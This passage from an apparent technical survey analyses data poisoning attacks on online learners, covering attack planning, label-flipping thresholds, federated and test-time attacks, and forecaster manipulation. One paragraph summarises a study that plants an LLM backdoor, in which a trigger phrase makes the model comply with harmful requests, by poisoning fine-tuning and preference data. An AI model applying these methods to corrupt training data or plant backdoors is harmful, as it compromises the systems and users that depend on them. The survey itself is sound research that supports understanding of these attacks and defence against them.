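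Incremental and Interval did the most damage overall in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most in the fully online one. Except on the synthetic data, these attacks clearly outperformed two simpler ones. One flipped the labels of K examples at the start, at the end or at random positions, whichever worked best. The other, called "Offline", created K poisoned examples with the method from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) and put them at random positions.

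Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that knowing the order of the stream makes an attacker stronger. This is probably true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the order. The Offline attacker uses the method of Biggio and colleagues, which derives its gradient from the optimal solution of a support vector machine. The victim is a logistic regression that takes 400 small steps and may not reach an optimum, so the attack doesn't account for the training procedure or the order. A cleaner test would optimise the poison for the real learner and then shuffle it.

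Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker fixes every change in advance, and it loses nothing by doing so when the learner is deterministic and the stream is fully known. Their results therefore don't show that reacting to the learner helps, although Bose and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attackers who adapt during training can beat static ones.

### Why the learning-rate schedule decides where to attack

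The positions that the attacks chose depend strongly on how the learning rate changes over time. A rough calculation explains most of the pattern. If we ignore the data term in Aₜ, the weight of example t in the final model is its learning rate times the fading from all later steps:

ηₜ (1 − cηₜ₊₁)(1 − cηₜ₊₂) ⋯ (1 − cη_T)

The table applies this formula to the published settings, with c = 0.4 and examples numbered from 1. The learning rates are those for the synthetic and image data. The last two columns show where the Incremental and Interval attacks made most of their changes.

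| Schedule | Learning rate | Weight of first example ÷ weight of last | Semi-online changes | Fully online changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.45 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay | 0.1/√t | 4.4 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay | 0.25/t | 230 | Start | Start |

Under fast decay, the learning rate for the last example is 1/400 of the rate for the first, and fading removes less than half of the first example's effect, so an attacker who controls the early examples largely determines the final model. All three attacks did more damage under this schedule than under the other two, and Teach-and-Reinforce used three quarters of its budget at the start.

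Early examples are decisive because the learning rate decays faster than the learner forgets. The general form of this schedule is η₀/(ct), and the experiments used η₀ = 0.1, or 0.2 for spam. With η₀ = 1, the forgetting would exactly cancel the decay, and the formula would give every example the same weight, 1/(cT).

Under slow decay, the simple formula gives the first example about four times the weight of the last, yet the semi-online attacks changed the end of the stream. The data term could explain this if it adds about 0.4 to c in the directions that matter to the attacker, which is plausible with 50 features. The last example would then outweigh the first. The misprint could also explain it. With 2c in place of c, the first and last examples have almost equal weight even without the data term, so an attack program with the same error would give early examples too little weight.

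In the fully online setting, an early change has longer to do harm because it affects every later model to some extent. The Interval attack therefore moved its changes to the start of the stream under all three schedules. The Incremental attack did the same on the synthetic and spam data but spread its changes out on the image data.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest a possible defence, which is to use the average of the second half of the models instead of the latest one. By the same rough calculation, this would do little under the constant schedule, because an attacker who knows about the averaging could strike earlier. The last example would lose almost all its influence, but an example in the middle of the stream would have 0.83 times the weight that the last one has without averaging. Averaging helps more if the data term makes the learner forget faster.

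Large neural networks show a related pattern. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) used the same product of matrices to estimate how much each training example affected the final model. They credit the formula to Hara and colleagues (2019). In Pythia-410M, a small language model, influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, then rose gradually towards the end. These scores are divided by the learning rate, so an attacker would have to multiply them by it again, which lowers the late scores if the rate decays.

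### How much the attacker really needs to know

Zhang and colleagues classify the attacks of Wang and Chaudhuri and of Burkard and Lagesse as clairvoyant. The backward pass does require future examples, because every one of them enters the product. In practice, though, what the attacker must know about those examples depends on the attack's objective.

An attacker who cares only about the final model and can act last needs hardly any knowledge of the stream. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analyse an attack that waits for the clean stream to end and then appends its own examples. Each example points along the straight line from the current model to the target. If the learner limits only the length of the feature vectors, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision. In their experiments,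 80 to 200 appended examples were usually enough to nearly reverse the classifier when the learner's filter was loose. The attacker needs to know the current model, the learning rule and when the stream ends.

The same paper tests the fully online case, which is harder, with a much weaker attacker. This attacker supplies only a tenth of the stream, at random positions, and has not seen any future data. At each of these positions, it runs one of the semi-online attacks from the current model. The damage depended on how hard the task was. On a breast cancer data set with nine features, the clean examples quickly undid the effect of the poison. On film reviews with 100 features, the learner made more errors than there were poisoned examples, at least when the filters were weak.

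Two theorems in the paper show that the damage an attacker can do depends on the task. Both assume a learning rate of 1 and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first task, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second task, each clean example has 10,000 features, only one of which is nonzero. With probability above 0.99, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. This is possible because a poisoned example can change the weights of all the features at once, while a clean example changes only one.

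Knowing the order also matters less than the 2018 experiments suggest, at least for neural networks that pass over their data several times. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) scaled up the backward pass. The main obstacle is memory, because the pass needs every intermediate model in reverse order. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few of these models and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

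They used it for one-shot poisoning of an image classifier. Changing 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The gain came from differentiating through the real training process, which the Offline attacker of 2018 did not do. Each time they improved the poison, they retrained the model from a new random start on newly shuffled data, so the attack did not depend on one data order. It did depend partly on the training procedure, which they had modified to make the gradients useful. With a standard procedure, the same poison cut accuracy less, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

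### Streaming classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed attacks on incrementally updated models as a subject for future research. Some newer experiments use far simpler attacks than those of 2018. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five streaming classifiers based on decision trees on network traffic from internet-connected devices. Their attacker flips labels at random or adds random noise to the features, without optimising anything.

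With 40% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of one classifier, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 90% to 19%. Two others, a Hoeffding tree and its adaptive version, stayed at exactly 94.2%. They were almost certainly not robust, because their precision and F1 scores match those of a classifier that always gives the more common answer and is right 94.2% of the time. They had the same scores on the clean stream, so they had apparently learned nothing that the flips could damage. When the attacker flipped every label, both dropped to 5.8%, the score for always giving the other answer.

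Many streaming systems also include a drift detector, which monitors the data for changes and can trigger retraining, so an attacker has a second target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier and such a detector together and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector.

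## Attacking without knowing the future data

The backward pass needs every later example in the stream, but a real attacker usually has only the examples that have already arrived. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker in this position in 2019. It can replace each clean example before the learner trains on it, but it cannot change earlier ones.

The attack depends on the current model, but this attacker does not have to observe it. The attacker knows the starting model and the update rule, and passes on every example, so it can compute each new model itself. An attacker who handled only part of the stream would have to estimate the model some other way.

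### The attack as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the present state, the chosen action and chance. Zhang and colleagues fill in its parts as follows:

- The state sₜ is the pair (θₜ, zₜ), the current model and the incoming clean example.
- The action aₜ is the altered example that the learner receives.
- The next model is f(θₜ, aₜ), and the next clean example is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution P.
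- The running cost g(sₜ, aₜ) is the perturbation cost plus λ times the harm cost, and the attacker discounts it by γᵗ as before.

The state includes the incoming example because the perturbation cost depends on that example. Bose and colleagues use no perturbation cost, so their state consists of the model alone.

The attacker wants the attack policy with the lowest expected discounted cost. Dynamic programming describes the best achievable cost V by

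V(θ, z) = min over a of [ g(θ, z, a) + γ E V(f(θ, a), z′) ],

where E averages over the next clean example z′, drawn from P. The attacker doesn't know P and so cannot compute this average. But P does not appear in the learner's update, because the altered example replaces the clean one completely. The future clean data matter only because they determine how much later alterations will cost.

### Planning on a sampled future

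The attacker can use past examples as a stand-in for P. With model predictive control, each step of the attack goes like this:

1. Add the newest clean example to the record of past examples.
2. Draw examples at random from the record to make up a possible future, h steps long including the present one.
3. Search for the h altered examples that minimise the total discounted cost over this future.
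4. Send the first altered example to the learner and throw the others away.
5. Wait for the next clean example and start again.

The plan leaves out all costs after h steps. It also fixes all h altered examples in advance, whereas a policy would react to each clean example as it came. Replanning makes up for much of this, since the attacker carries out only the first step of each plan. The attacker could average over many sampled futures, but Zhang and colleagues found that a single future was enough.

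The search in step 3 is not convex, even for simple learners. It was run with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver that finds local optima. With a horizon of h = 1, the method is the same as the greedy attack, and a longer horizon moves it closer to full planning.

### Learning a policy in advance

The attacker can instead do the hard computation once, before the attack. Zhang and colleagues did this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a 2015 reinforcement-learning method that suits continuous actions, such as choosing feature vectors.

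DDPG trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the total discounted cost of sending a given altered example in a given state. It learns by comparing this estimate with the cost of one simulated step plus its estimate for the next state. The actor is the attack policy, which turns a state into an altered example. The critic's gradient indicates how a small change to that example would affect the total cost, and training uses this gradient to adjust the actor to lower the cost.

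In the experiments on real data, the attacker trained the actor on 1,000 examples collected before the attack and then froze it. Running the actor takes almost no time, whereas the planner must solve a new optimisation problem for every example. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend planning for problems of moderate size with infrequent updates, such as once a day, and a learned policy for large problems with rapid updates. The planner adds each new example to its record, so unlike a frozen policy, it can correct a poor initial estimate of P.

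DDPG also does not need a formula for the learner's update, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it works in the black-box setting too. The algorithm does, but an attacker would still need a simulator or many trials on the real learner. The policy also takes the current model as an input, and an attacker who doesn't know the update rule cannot compute that model from the data.

### What the experiments found

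The first test used a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters and moves both cluster centres a little with each example. The clean data came from two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. The learner's centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3, so the clean data pulled them the wrong way. With η = 0.01, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the discounted costs over 500 steps were:

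| Attack | Total cost | Share of the clairvoyant attack's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Planning | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

Knowing the whole future was therefore worth almost nothing here, while looking well beyond the next step was worth a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 300-step attacks on ten streams made from real data sets, five for logistic regression and five for clustering. They reduced any data set with more than 30 features to 30. To make the comparison fair, they chose the planner's horizon so that all 300 steps would take no longer than training the DDPG policy, which took 24 hours on a desktop processor. This limit allowed almost five minutes of planning per altered example.

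The 24-hour cap allowed a horizon of 80 steps in seven of the streams, and the planner matched the clairvoyant attack on all seven. In the other three, all logistic regressions with 25 or 30 features, the cap allowed only 20 steps, and the planner did worse than both the clairvoyant attack and the learned policy. The shorter horizon probably reflects the solver more than planning itself, because a backward pass computes the gradients for all h planned examples at once.

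A rough calculation with the averaging learner shows why 20 steps are too few. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a 20-step plan includes only about a third of an altered example's discounted effect on the model, while an 80-step plan includes about four fifths.

The planner and the learned policy both made large changes early and small ones later. On four of the five logistic-regression streams, their cumulative costs rose steeply in the first 50 rounds, above those of the greedy attack and of no attack, and then fell much faster. The changes shrink because, as with the patient attacker of the averaging learner, the attacker only has to offset the pull of the clean data once the model is near the target. This adds less cost than moving the model there, but it has to continue indefinitely. If the attacker stopped, an averaging learner with η = 0.01 would lose half of the induced shift in 69 steps.

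The greedy attack was a weak baseline because its weight on harm had not been tuned; Margiotta and colleagues later tuned this weight. In the paper's formula for logistic regression, the harm cost also depends on the current model rather than the next one, so a greedy attacker using it would leave every example unchanged. The reported greedy costs are slightly below those of no attack, so the code probably used the next model.

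The streams also made it easier for an attacker to learn from past data. Each stream was sampled with replacement from a fixed data set, so its distribution never changed. The sonar data set, for example, has only 208 examples, and 1,000 random draws would include about 99% of them. An attacker who had seen those draws already had nearly every example that would arrive later, and was missing only their order.

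### What the guarantee is worth

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by planning with an estimate P̂ instead of P. The error of the estimate is ε = ∫|P̂(z) − P(z)| dz, which lies between 0 and 2. If the running cost is always between 0 and C_max, the policy that is best for P̂ has an expected cost at most

γ C_max ε / (1 − γ)²

above that of the truly best policy.

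The proof first compares the expected cost of one fixed policy under P and under P̂. Total discounted costs lie between 0 and C_max/(1 − γ), so using the wrong distribution for the next example changes the expected future cost by at most γεC_max/(2(1 − γ)). The same error can occur at every later step, which multiplies this limit by 1/(1 − γ). The full bound is twice the result because the attacker can both underestimate the cost of the policy it chooses and overestimate the cost of the best one.

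The costs of any two policies differ by at most C_max/(1 − γ), so the theorem's bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/γ. All the experiments use γ = 0.99, which puts this threshold at about 0.01. For the sonar data, an estimate from 1,000 draws typically has an ε of about 0.36. The theorem then bounds the loss at about 3,600 C_max, but the loss can never exceed 100 C_max. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take around 1.3 million past examples.

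In the two-cluster experiment, the planner achieved 99.6% of the clairvoyant saving even though its estimate of the data distribution had the largest possible error, ε = 2. Any finite list of past examples, used as it stands, has this error with respect to a continuous distribution. If the attacker smooths the list into a density, the error shrinks as data accumulate, but very slowly when there are many features. At the rate the paper cites, with 30 features and the paper's constant s set to 2, halving the error takes 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) times as many examples.

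A better proof would not change this much. The theorem extends the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the error in the predicted probabilities grow at every step without limit, until it exceeds the total probability. For a fixed policy, they prove that the largest possible error is

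C_max [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)) ].

They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. Doubling it, as before, raises the useful range of ε at γ = 0.99 only from 0.01 to 0.02. The worst case in their proof includes a state that the process can enter but never leave. An attacker who can keep steering the learner back towards the target does not face such a state.

### Why so little knowledge is enough

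The bound depends on how well the attacker knows the whole distribution, but the attacker may need only a few facts about it. The averaging learner shows this exactly. Take η = 0.1, a target of 1 and a weight of 10 on harm, as in the earlier example, but let the clean examples be random with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the best policy depends on the future data only through their mean, a property that control theorists call certainty equivalence. The policy with the lowest long-run cost is approximately

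u = 2.67 − 1.94θ + 0.78z,

where z is the incoming clean example. The long-run costs per step are:

| Attacker | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10.53 |
| Greedy | 3.03 |
| Plans with a mean estimated from ten past examples | 1.16 on average |
| Plans with the true distribution | 1.12 |
| Clairvoyant | 1.07 |

An attacker who has seen only ten examples, and never updates its estimate of P, does about 3% worse on its objective than one who knows P. If the clean data are normally distributed, those ten examples give an ε of 2, the worst possible value. Even an attacker who wrongly believes that the mean is 1, which is one standard deviation off, does only 0.34 worse per step.

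Real learners are not linear, so their attackers need to know more about the data than its mean. The results on real data suggest that attackers still don't need to know much, as long as the distribution is stable. None of these experiments used a drifting stream, where planning from old examples could produce poor attacks and a frozen policy could not adjust to the change.

### Larger learners and less knowledge

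Researchers soon applied the same approach to federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022) estimate the distribution of the devices' data from the server's updates, build a simulator from that estimate, and use it to learn an attack policy. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) uses such simulated attacks to train a defence.

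*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not use forecasting. The attacker controls 10% of the devices and knows the current shared model, but not the rule by which the server combines updates. The attacker uses sliding mode control, which means measuring the distance to a target model in each round and choosing an input that should shrink it at a fixed rate. An extra term changes sign depending on which side of the planned course the system is on. The attacker can therefore aim for a chosen loss of accuracy, such as 10%, at a chosen speed. The largest model tested was ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters.

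The paper proves that the model converges to the target, but the proof does not apply if the server discards the malicious updates, because the control law divides by their effect on the shared model, which is then zero. The method also alters the updates that devices send to the server, which gives an attacker much more direct control than altering data.

The closest successor on data streams concerns test-time adaptation, in which a deployed classifier keeps adjusting to users' unlabelled inputs. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows the original model but cannot see the current one or other users' inputs. Ordinary black-box attacks, which probe a fixed model with many slightly different queries, fail here because every query changes the model. The attacker therefore keeps a stand-in model and, after each query it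 submits, trains the stand-in to reproduce the real model's answers.

Tracking the model in this way made the attack clearly more effective. In Su and colleagues' experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error on other users' images across three adaptation methods was about 19% without an attack. One attack raised it to 28% when computed on the original model, to 42% with the stand-in, and to 45% with full access to the current model. This is better evidence that watching the learner helps an attacker than anything in the clairvoyant experiments.

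The damage depended mainly on the learner. The strongest attack raised the error of TENT, a simple adaptation method, from 20% to 74%, but raised the error of ROID, which averages its weights over time, only from 16% to 19%. With a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the largest increases were from 63% to 78% for TENT and from 53% to 60% for ROID. These attacks optimise each batch against the current stand-in without simulating the learner's later updates, so the results do not show whether an attack that plans ahead could overcome the sturdier methods.

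Other learned attacks differ more from the original problem. According to *CheatAgent* (2025), the PoisonRec attack was the first to use reinforcement learning against a black-box recommender system. Bokang Zhang, Junfeng Wu and colleagues (2024) and *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* extend black-box attacks to reinforcement learners. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) trains a DDPG policy to poison speech recordings and then freezes it, much as the 2019 attack did. But its steps are successive edits to a single recording, and it produces a poisoned data set for one-shot training.

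Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, attack the largest models in this line of work, language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They poison successive training stages to plant a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Clean training on human preferences afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

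Poisoning both stages was much more effective than poisoning only one. When the second stage used a separately trained reward model, poisoning 5% of its preference data achieved little by itself but brought back a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When the second stage trained directly on preferences, Sanderson and colleagues compared poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs with poisoning 1% of them plus 0.5% of the refusal examples. The split attack reached a high success rate sooner, even though it poisoned only about 22 refusal examples.

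The attacker here chooses at most three poisoning rates, all before training starts, and picks the examples at random. The results show that the effect of poison in one stage can depend on poison in another, so planning across stages should help the attacker. Planning such an attack would require a simulator of the whole training process, or at least a smaller model that responds to poison in the same way.

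## How strong a permanent label attack must be

Margiotta and colleagues worked out the long-run state of a learner when an attacker never stops altering its labels. Their analysis uses three functions of the same form: a "teacher" that produces the clean labels, a "student" that is the learner, and a target that the attacker wants the student to copy. In the simplest case all three are linear, with output wᵀx/√D for D features.

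As before, the attacker replaces each label y in a batch of P examples with y(1 − a) + y\*a, where values of a above 1 overshoot the target y\*.

Let E be the mean squared difference between the target's outputs and the teacher's. Each step adds ½CEa² to the attacker's loss for the perturbation, plus half the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the target's. C sets how heavily altering labels is penalized, so 1/C measures the strength of the attack. The student's relative distance d from the teacher is 0 when its outputs match the teacher's and 1 when they match the target's.

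### The resting point for large batches

In a very large batch, chance differences between examples average out. If the features have variance 1, a student that starts at the teacher moves along the straight line to the target:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)dₜ + r aₜ, with r = η/D.

This is the averaging learner again, with a in the role of the altered example. Under a constant a, the student comes to rest at d = a. The harm cost there is ½E(1 − a)², so after dividing by ½E the attacker has to minimise Ca² + (1 − a)². The minimum is at

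a = d = 1/(C + 1).

The earlier scalar example corresponds to C = 0.1, which gives 10/11 as before.

Margiotta and colleagues derive the same result from Pontryagin's principle, assuming that the long run dominates the attacker's total cost. The optimum is slightly lower for an attacker who discounts the future. With r = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the values in most of their experiments, it would be about 0.44 instead of 0.5 at C = 1.

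### Why accuracy collapses at C = 1

Suppose the attacker wants every label flipped, so that the target is the teacher with its sign reversed. At distance d the student's weights are then (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. Below d = ½ the student gives every input the right sign, and above ½ it gives every input the wrong one. Since d = 1/(C + 1), accuracy is 100% for C above 1 and 0% for C below 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but the equation before it agrees with this.)

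C is only the attacker's weighting of effort against harm. In the data itself, the attacker must move the labels, on average, more than halfway to their opposites, which becomes worthwhile at C = 1.

The student itself changes gradually. At C = 1.5 its outputs have already shrunk to a fifth of their clean size, while its accuracy is still perfect. Monitoring the size of the outputs would therefore reveal the attack much earlier than monitoring only accuracy, which shows no change until it collapses.

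The squared error on clean data is also smooth. It equals d²E, so for weak attacks it grows with the square of the attack strength. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a similar rule for poison mixed into the training data at a fixed rate. The damage generally grows with the square of that rate if the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined. In their language-model runs, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data. Neither result includes a jump, because both concern loss rather than accuracy.

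The jump also depends on the target being the teacher's exact opposite. If the target's weights are perpendicular to the teacher's and have the same length, the error rate on normally distributed inputs rises gradually, to 25% at d = ½ and 50% at d = 1.

### Why small batches help the attacker

With small batches the attacker can exploit chance differences between them. Let g be the gap between the target's output and the clean label on one example, scaled so that its mean square is 1, and let m be the average of g² over the batch. When the student is at distance d, a well-tuned greedy attacker chooses approximately

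a = (1 − d)m/C.

The effect of a given a on the student is also proportional to m. The attacker therefore pushes hardest on the batches where pushing works best, and its average push is (1 − d)/C times the mean of m². For normally distributed inputs that mean is 1 + 2/P. The clean labels pull back with strength d, and the two forces balance at

d = 1/((P/(P + 2))C + 1).

At C = 1 this gives:

| Batch size P | Average student's distance d | Average blend a |
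|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker moves the student further with single examples than with large batches, while mixing in half as much of the target. The average student passes the halfway point at C = 3 for single examples and at C = 1.2 for batches of ten. Accuracy no longer jumps at the halfway point, because the student keeps fluctuating around its average position. The transition becomes sharper as the batches grow.

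If the attacker can choose a separate value of a for each example, it gets the single-example result, d = 1/(C/3 + 1), at any batch size, but it must compute P numbers per batch instead of one. The 3 comes from the normal distribution, whose fourth moment is three times its squared variance. Other input distributions would give a different number.

This advantage depends on how the model defines the cost of a perturbation. The cost is a function of a, but the change in a label is a times the gap. A blend of 0.5 therefore has the same cost whether it shifts a label slightly or greatly, so the attacker prefers large shifts. If the cost were based on the squared change in the labels instead, the attacker's best greedy blend would be (1 − d)/C for every batch, and the student would rest at 1/(C + 1) whatever the batch size. The small-batch formula is therefore too pessimistic for a learner whose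 filter reacts to large label changes.

### Clean data in the mix

Often the attacker reaches only a fraction ρ of each batch. The average student then rests at

d = 1/((P/(ρP + 2))C + 1),

which for large batches is close to 1/(C/ρ + 1). Clean data therefore raise the effective cost from C to C/ρ. With C = 1 and a tenth of the examples poisoned, d falls from 0.5 to 0.09, or to 0.11 for batches of 100.

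The formula assumes an attacker who doesn't know that the clean examples are there. Whether this ignorance hurts the attacker depends on how the attack's cost is counted. If only the altered examples count, C/ρ is also the effective cost for a fully informed attacker in large batches. If the same blend has the same cost however few examples it alters, an informed attacker would attack more weakly, and the effective cost would be C/ρ². The cost of the uninformed attacker's perturbations in the example would then exceed what it gained in harm.

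Access to only part of the stream also limits how far an attacker can move the student, as it does with the averaging learner. If a cannot exceed 1 and the batches are large, blending the same amount into a random share ρ of the examples moves the student no further than d = ρ, so an attacker would need to alter more than half the stream to collapse the accuracy.

An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs to change far fewer. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an attacker who controls a share k of each batch and may flip a fraction b of the labels in that share. In each round, the attacker ranks its labels by how far flipping each one would turn the averaged gradient away from the honest direction, then flips the highest-ranked ones. They report serious damage with only 5% of all labels flipped. For the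 same overall share of flipped labels, kb, the attack can do more harm when k is large and b is small than the reverse.

The linear model gives a reason for this. With large batches and normally distributed inputs, reversing the 12% of labels with the largest gaps is enough to move the student to the halfway point. An attacker who has access to only 12% of the examples, and reverses all their labels, moves the student to 0.12.

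### When a greedy attack is good enough

These results rely on greedy attacks, which did badly in the 2019 experiments of Zhang and colleagues because they gave no extra weight to the harm at the next step. Repeating the earlier scalar calculation with a weight of k on that harm gives a resting point of k/(k + 1). This is 0.5 for k = 1 and 10/11, the long-run optimum, for k = 10.

The right weight is the ratio of an altered example's total future effect to its effect on the next step. The ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 in the scalar example and D/η in the linear student. For an averaging learner with the 2019 learning rate of 0.01 and discount factor of 0.99, it would have been about 50.

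With the correct weight, the attacker settles at the same point as the planner but takes a less efficient path there. In the scalar example, the calibrated attacker follows u = 5 − 4.5θ, so it starts with u = 5, while the planner starts with 2.67. Its total cost is about 9 higher by the time both settle. It also responds less efficiently than the planner to randomness: if the clean examples have variance 1, its long-run cost is 1.25 per step, compared with 1.12 for the planner and 3.03 for the uncalibrated attacker.

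Margiotta and colleagues found much the same in simulations with batches of one. For a linear student and a perceptron with a nonlinear output, calibrated greedy attacks did only slightly worse than clairvoyant ones on the attacker's objective, and they beat a constant blend and a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The greedy blends were usually larger than the clairvoyant ones, except when the clairvoyant attacker used large blends to exploit a good opportunity. For a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, the clairvoyant attack was too hard to compute, so it is unknown how close the greedy attack came to it.

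Calibration can correct a greedy attack's short-sightedness only if the attack weighs effort against harm, because it works by adjusting that balance. The greedy teaching rule that took 10,581 steps minimised distance alone, so multiplying that distance by any weight would have changed nothing. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker has a fixed budget instead of a cost. They prove that its choice is the best for each round when the learner averages its gradients, but that doesn't make it the best over the whole run. Mignacco and Mori similarly warn that a training schedule that makes the greatest possible improvement at each step does not generally produce the best final model.

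### Tests on images

The 2023 paper also tested greedy attacks on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST) and cats from dogs (CIFAR-10). On MNIST, the attacks targeted a logistic regression on ten features and LeNet, a small convolutional network, while all parameters were still training. On CIFAR-10, they targeted VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, while only the last layer was still training.

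Accuracy collapsed in all four once the attack was strong enough, and smaller batches made the attack more effective. The distances roughly followed the linear formula. However, VGG11 and ResNet18 never quite matched the teacher when the attack was weak, or the target when it was strong, because their training included weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

This is good evidence that the threshold does not require normally distributed inputs, but weaker evidence about deep networks. The last layer of VGG11 and ResNet18 had ten inputs and one output, so the part under attack was nearly as simple as the linear student. LeNet was the only deep network trained in full, and its results come from single runs because calibrating the attack took so long. The clean labels were also unusually convenient because they came from a network with the same architecture as the student, so an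 unattacked student could in principle fit them perfectly.

### What the formulas leave out

All the derivations assume that examples are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, and that the attacker can wait. At r = 0.02, a constant blend covers half the distance to its resting point in 34 batches, and the student recovers at the same rate if the attacker stops. Complex networks respond more slowly, and Margiotta and colleagues note that the attack itself slows learning. An attacker with a deadline would need a calculation with a fixed horizon.

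The student also has no defence. Weight decay is the closest thing to one in the experiments, but it would not change the halfway condition in the linear model because it shrinks the weights without changing their sign.

Besides their impossibility theorem, Hu and Duan prove that their learner can still converge if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, or poisons them constantly with bounded changes that average out to zero. Blending every batch towards the same target meets neither condition, because it causes a lasting shift in one direction. A defender has no statistical way to tell that shift from a real change in the data.

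## Steering forecasters and controllers through the values they observe

An attacker can steer a forecaster without changing its parameters. A forecaster predicts from the recent values of a series, such as prices or web traffic, so anyone who can alter those values can alter the predictions. In control terms, the state is then the recent history of the series rather than the model.

The standard example is the autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values:

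xₜ = θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θₚxₜ₋ₚ

Some versions add a constant. To predict further ahead, the forecaster treats its own prediction as an observed value and applies the formula again. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives an example with p = 2, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. If the series is 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

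An attacker can change either the recent values that a trained model reads or the older data used to train it. Changing the recent values affects only the forecasts that depend on them, while changing the training data affects every forecast the model makes. Researchers call both attacks "poisoning", although only the second changes the training data.

### Changing all the recent values at once

The attacker of Alfeld and colleagues knows the weights, sees all p recent values and can change them together, as a company might when it misreports its past figures. If the attacker raises Monday's value by a and Tuesday's by b, the forecasts become:

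- Wednesday: 0.4 − 0.6a + 0.5b
- Thursday: −1 − 0.3a − 0.35b
- Friday: −0.74 + 0.21a − 0.475b

With no limit on a and b, the attacker can choose any forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, but these determine Friday's. For example, the attacker cannot produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 for the three days, because the forecaster would predict 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 for Friday. The best changes are not always obvious. The smallest changes that raise Friday's forecast by 1 are to raise Monday's value by 0.78 and lower Tuesday's by 1.76.

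In general, the attacked forecasts are the clean ones plus Gδ, where δ lists the changes and the matrix G gives their effects. Let e be the gap between the attacker's target and the clean forecasts. The attacker minimises

(Gδ − e)ᵀW(Gδ − e) + λδᵀHδ,

where W weights the days by importance and H sets the price of each change. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best attack directly:

δ = (GᵀWG + λH)⁻¹GᵀWe.

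Hard limits on δ turn this into a quadratic programme, which standard software solves exactly. An attacker who controls a network of hijacked computers faces such limits, for example, because they can add fake visits to a website only up to a daily maximum and cannot remove real ones.

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, with p = 5 and forecasts for ten days. The attacker could only raise past values, by a total of at most 0.1. One attacker wanted the forecasts for days 5 and 10 to peak at 0.15 above the average price, and came close to the best achievable result. Another wanted dips of the same size on those days. It produced the dip on day 10 but not the one on day 5, which would have required changes outside the limits.

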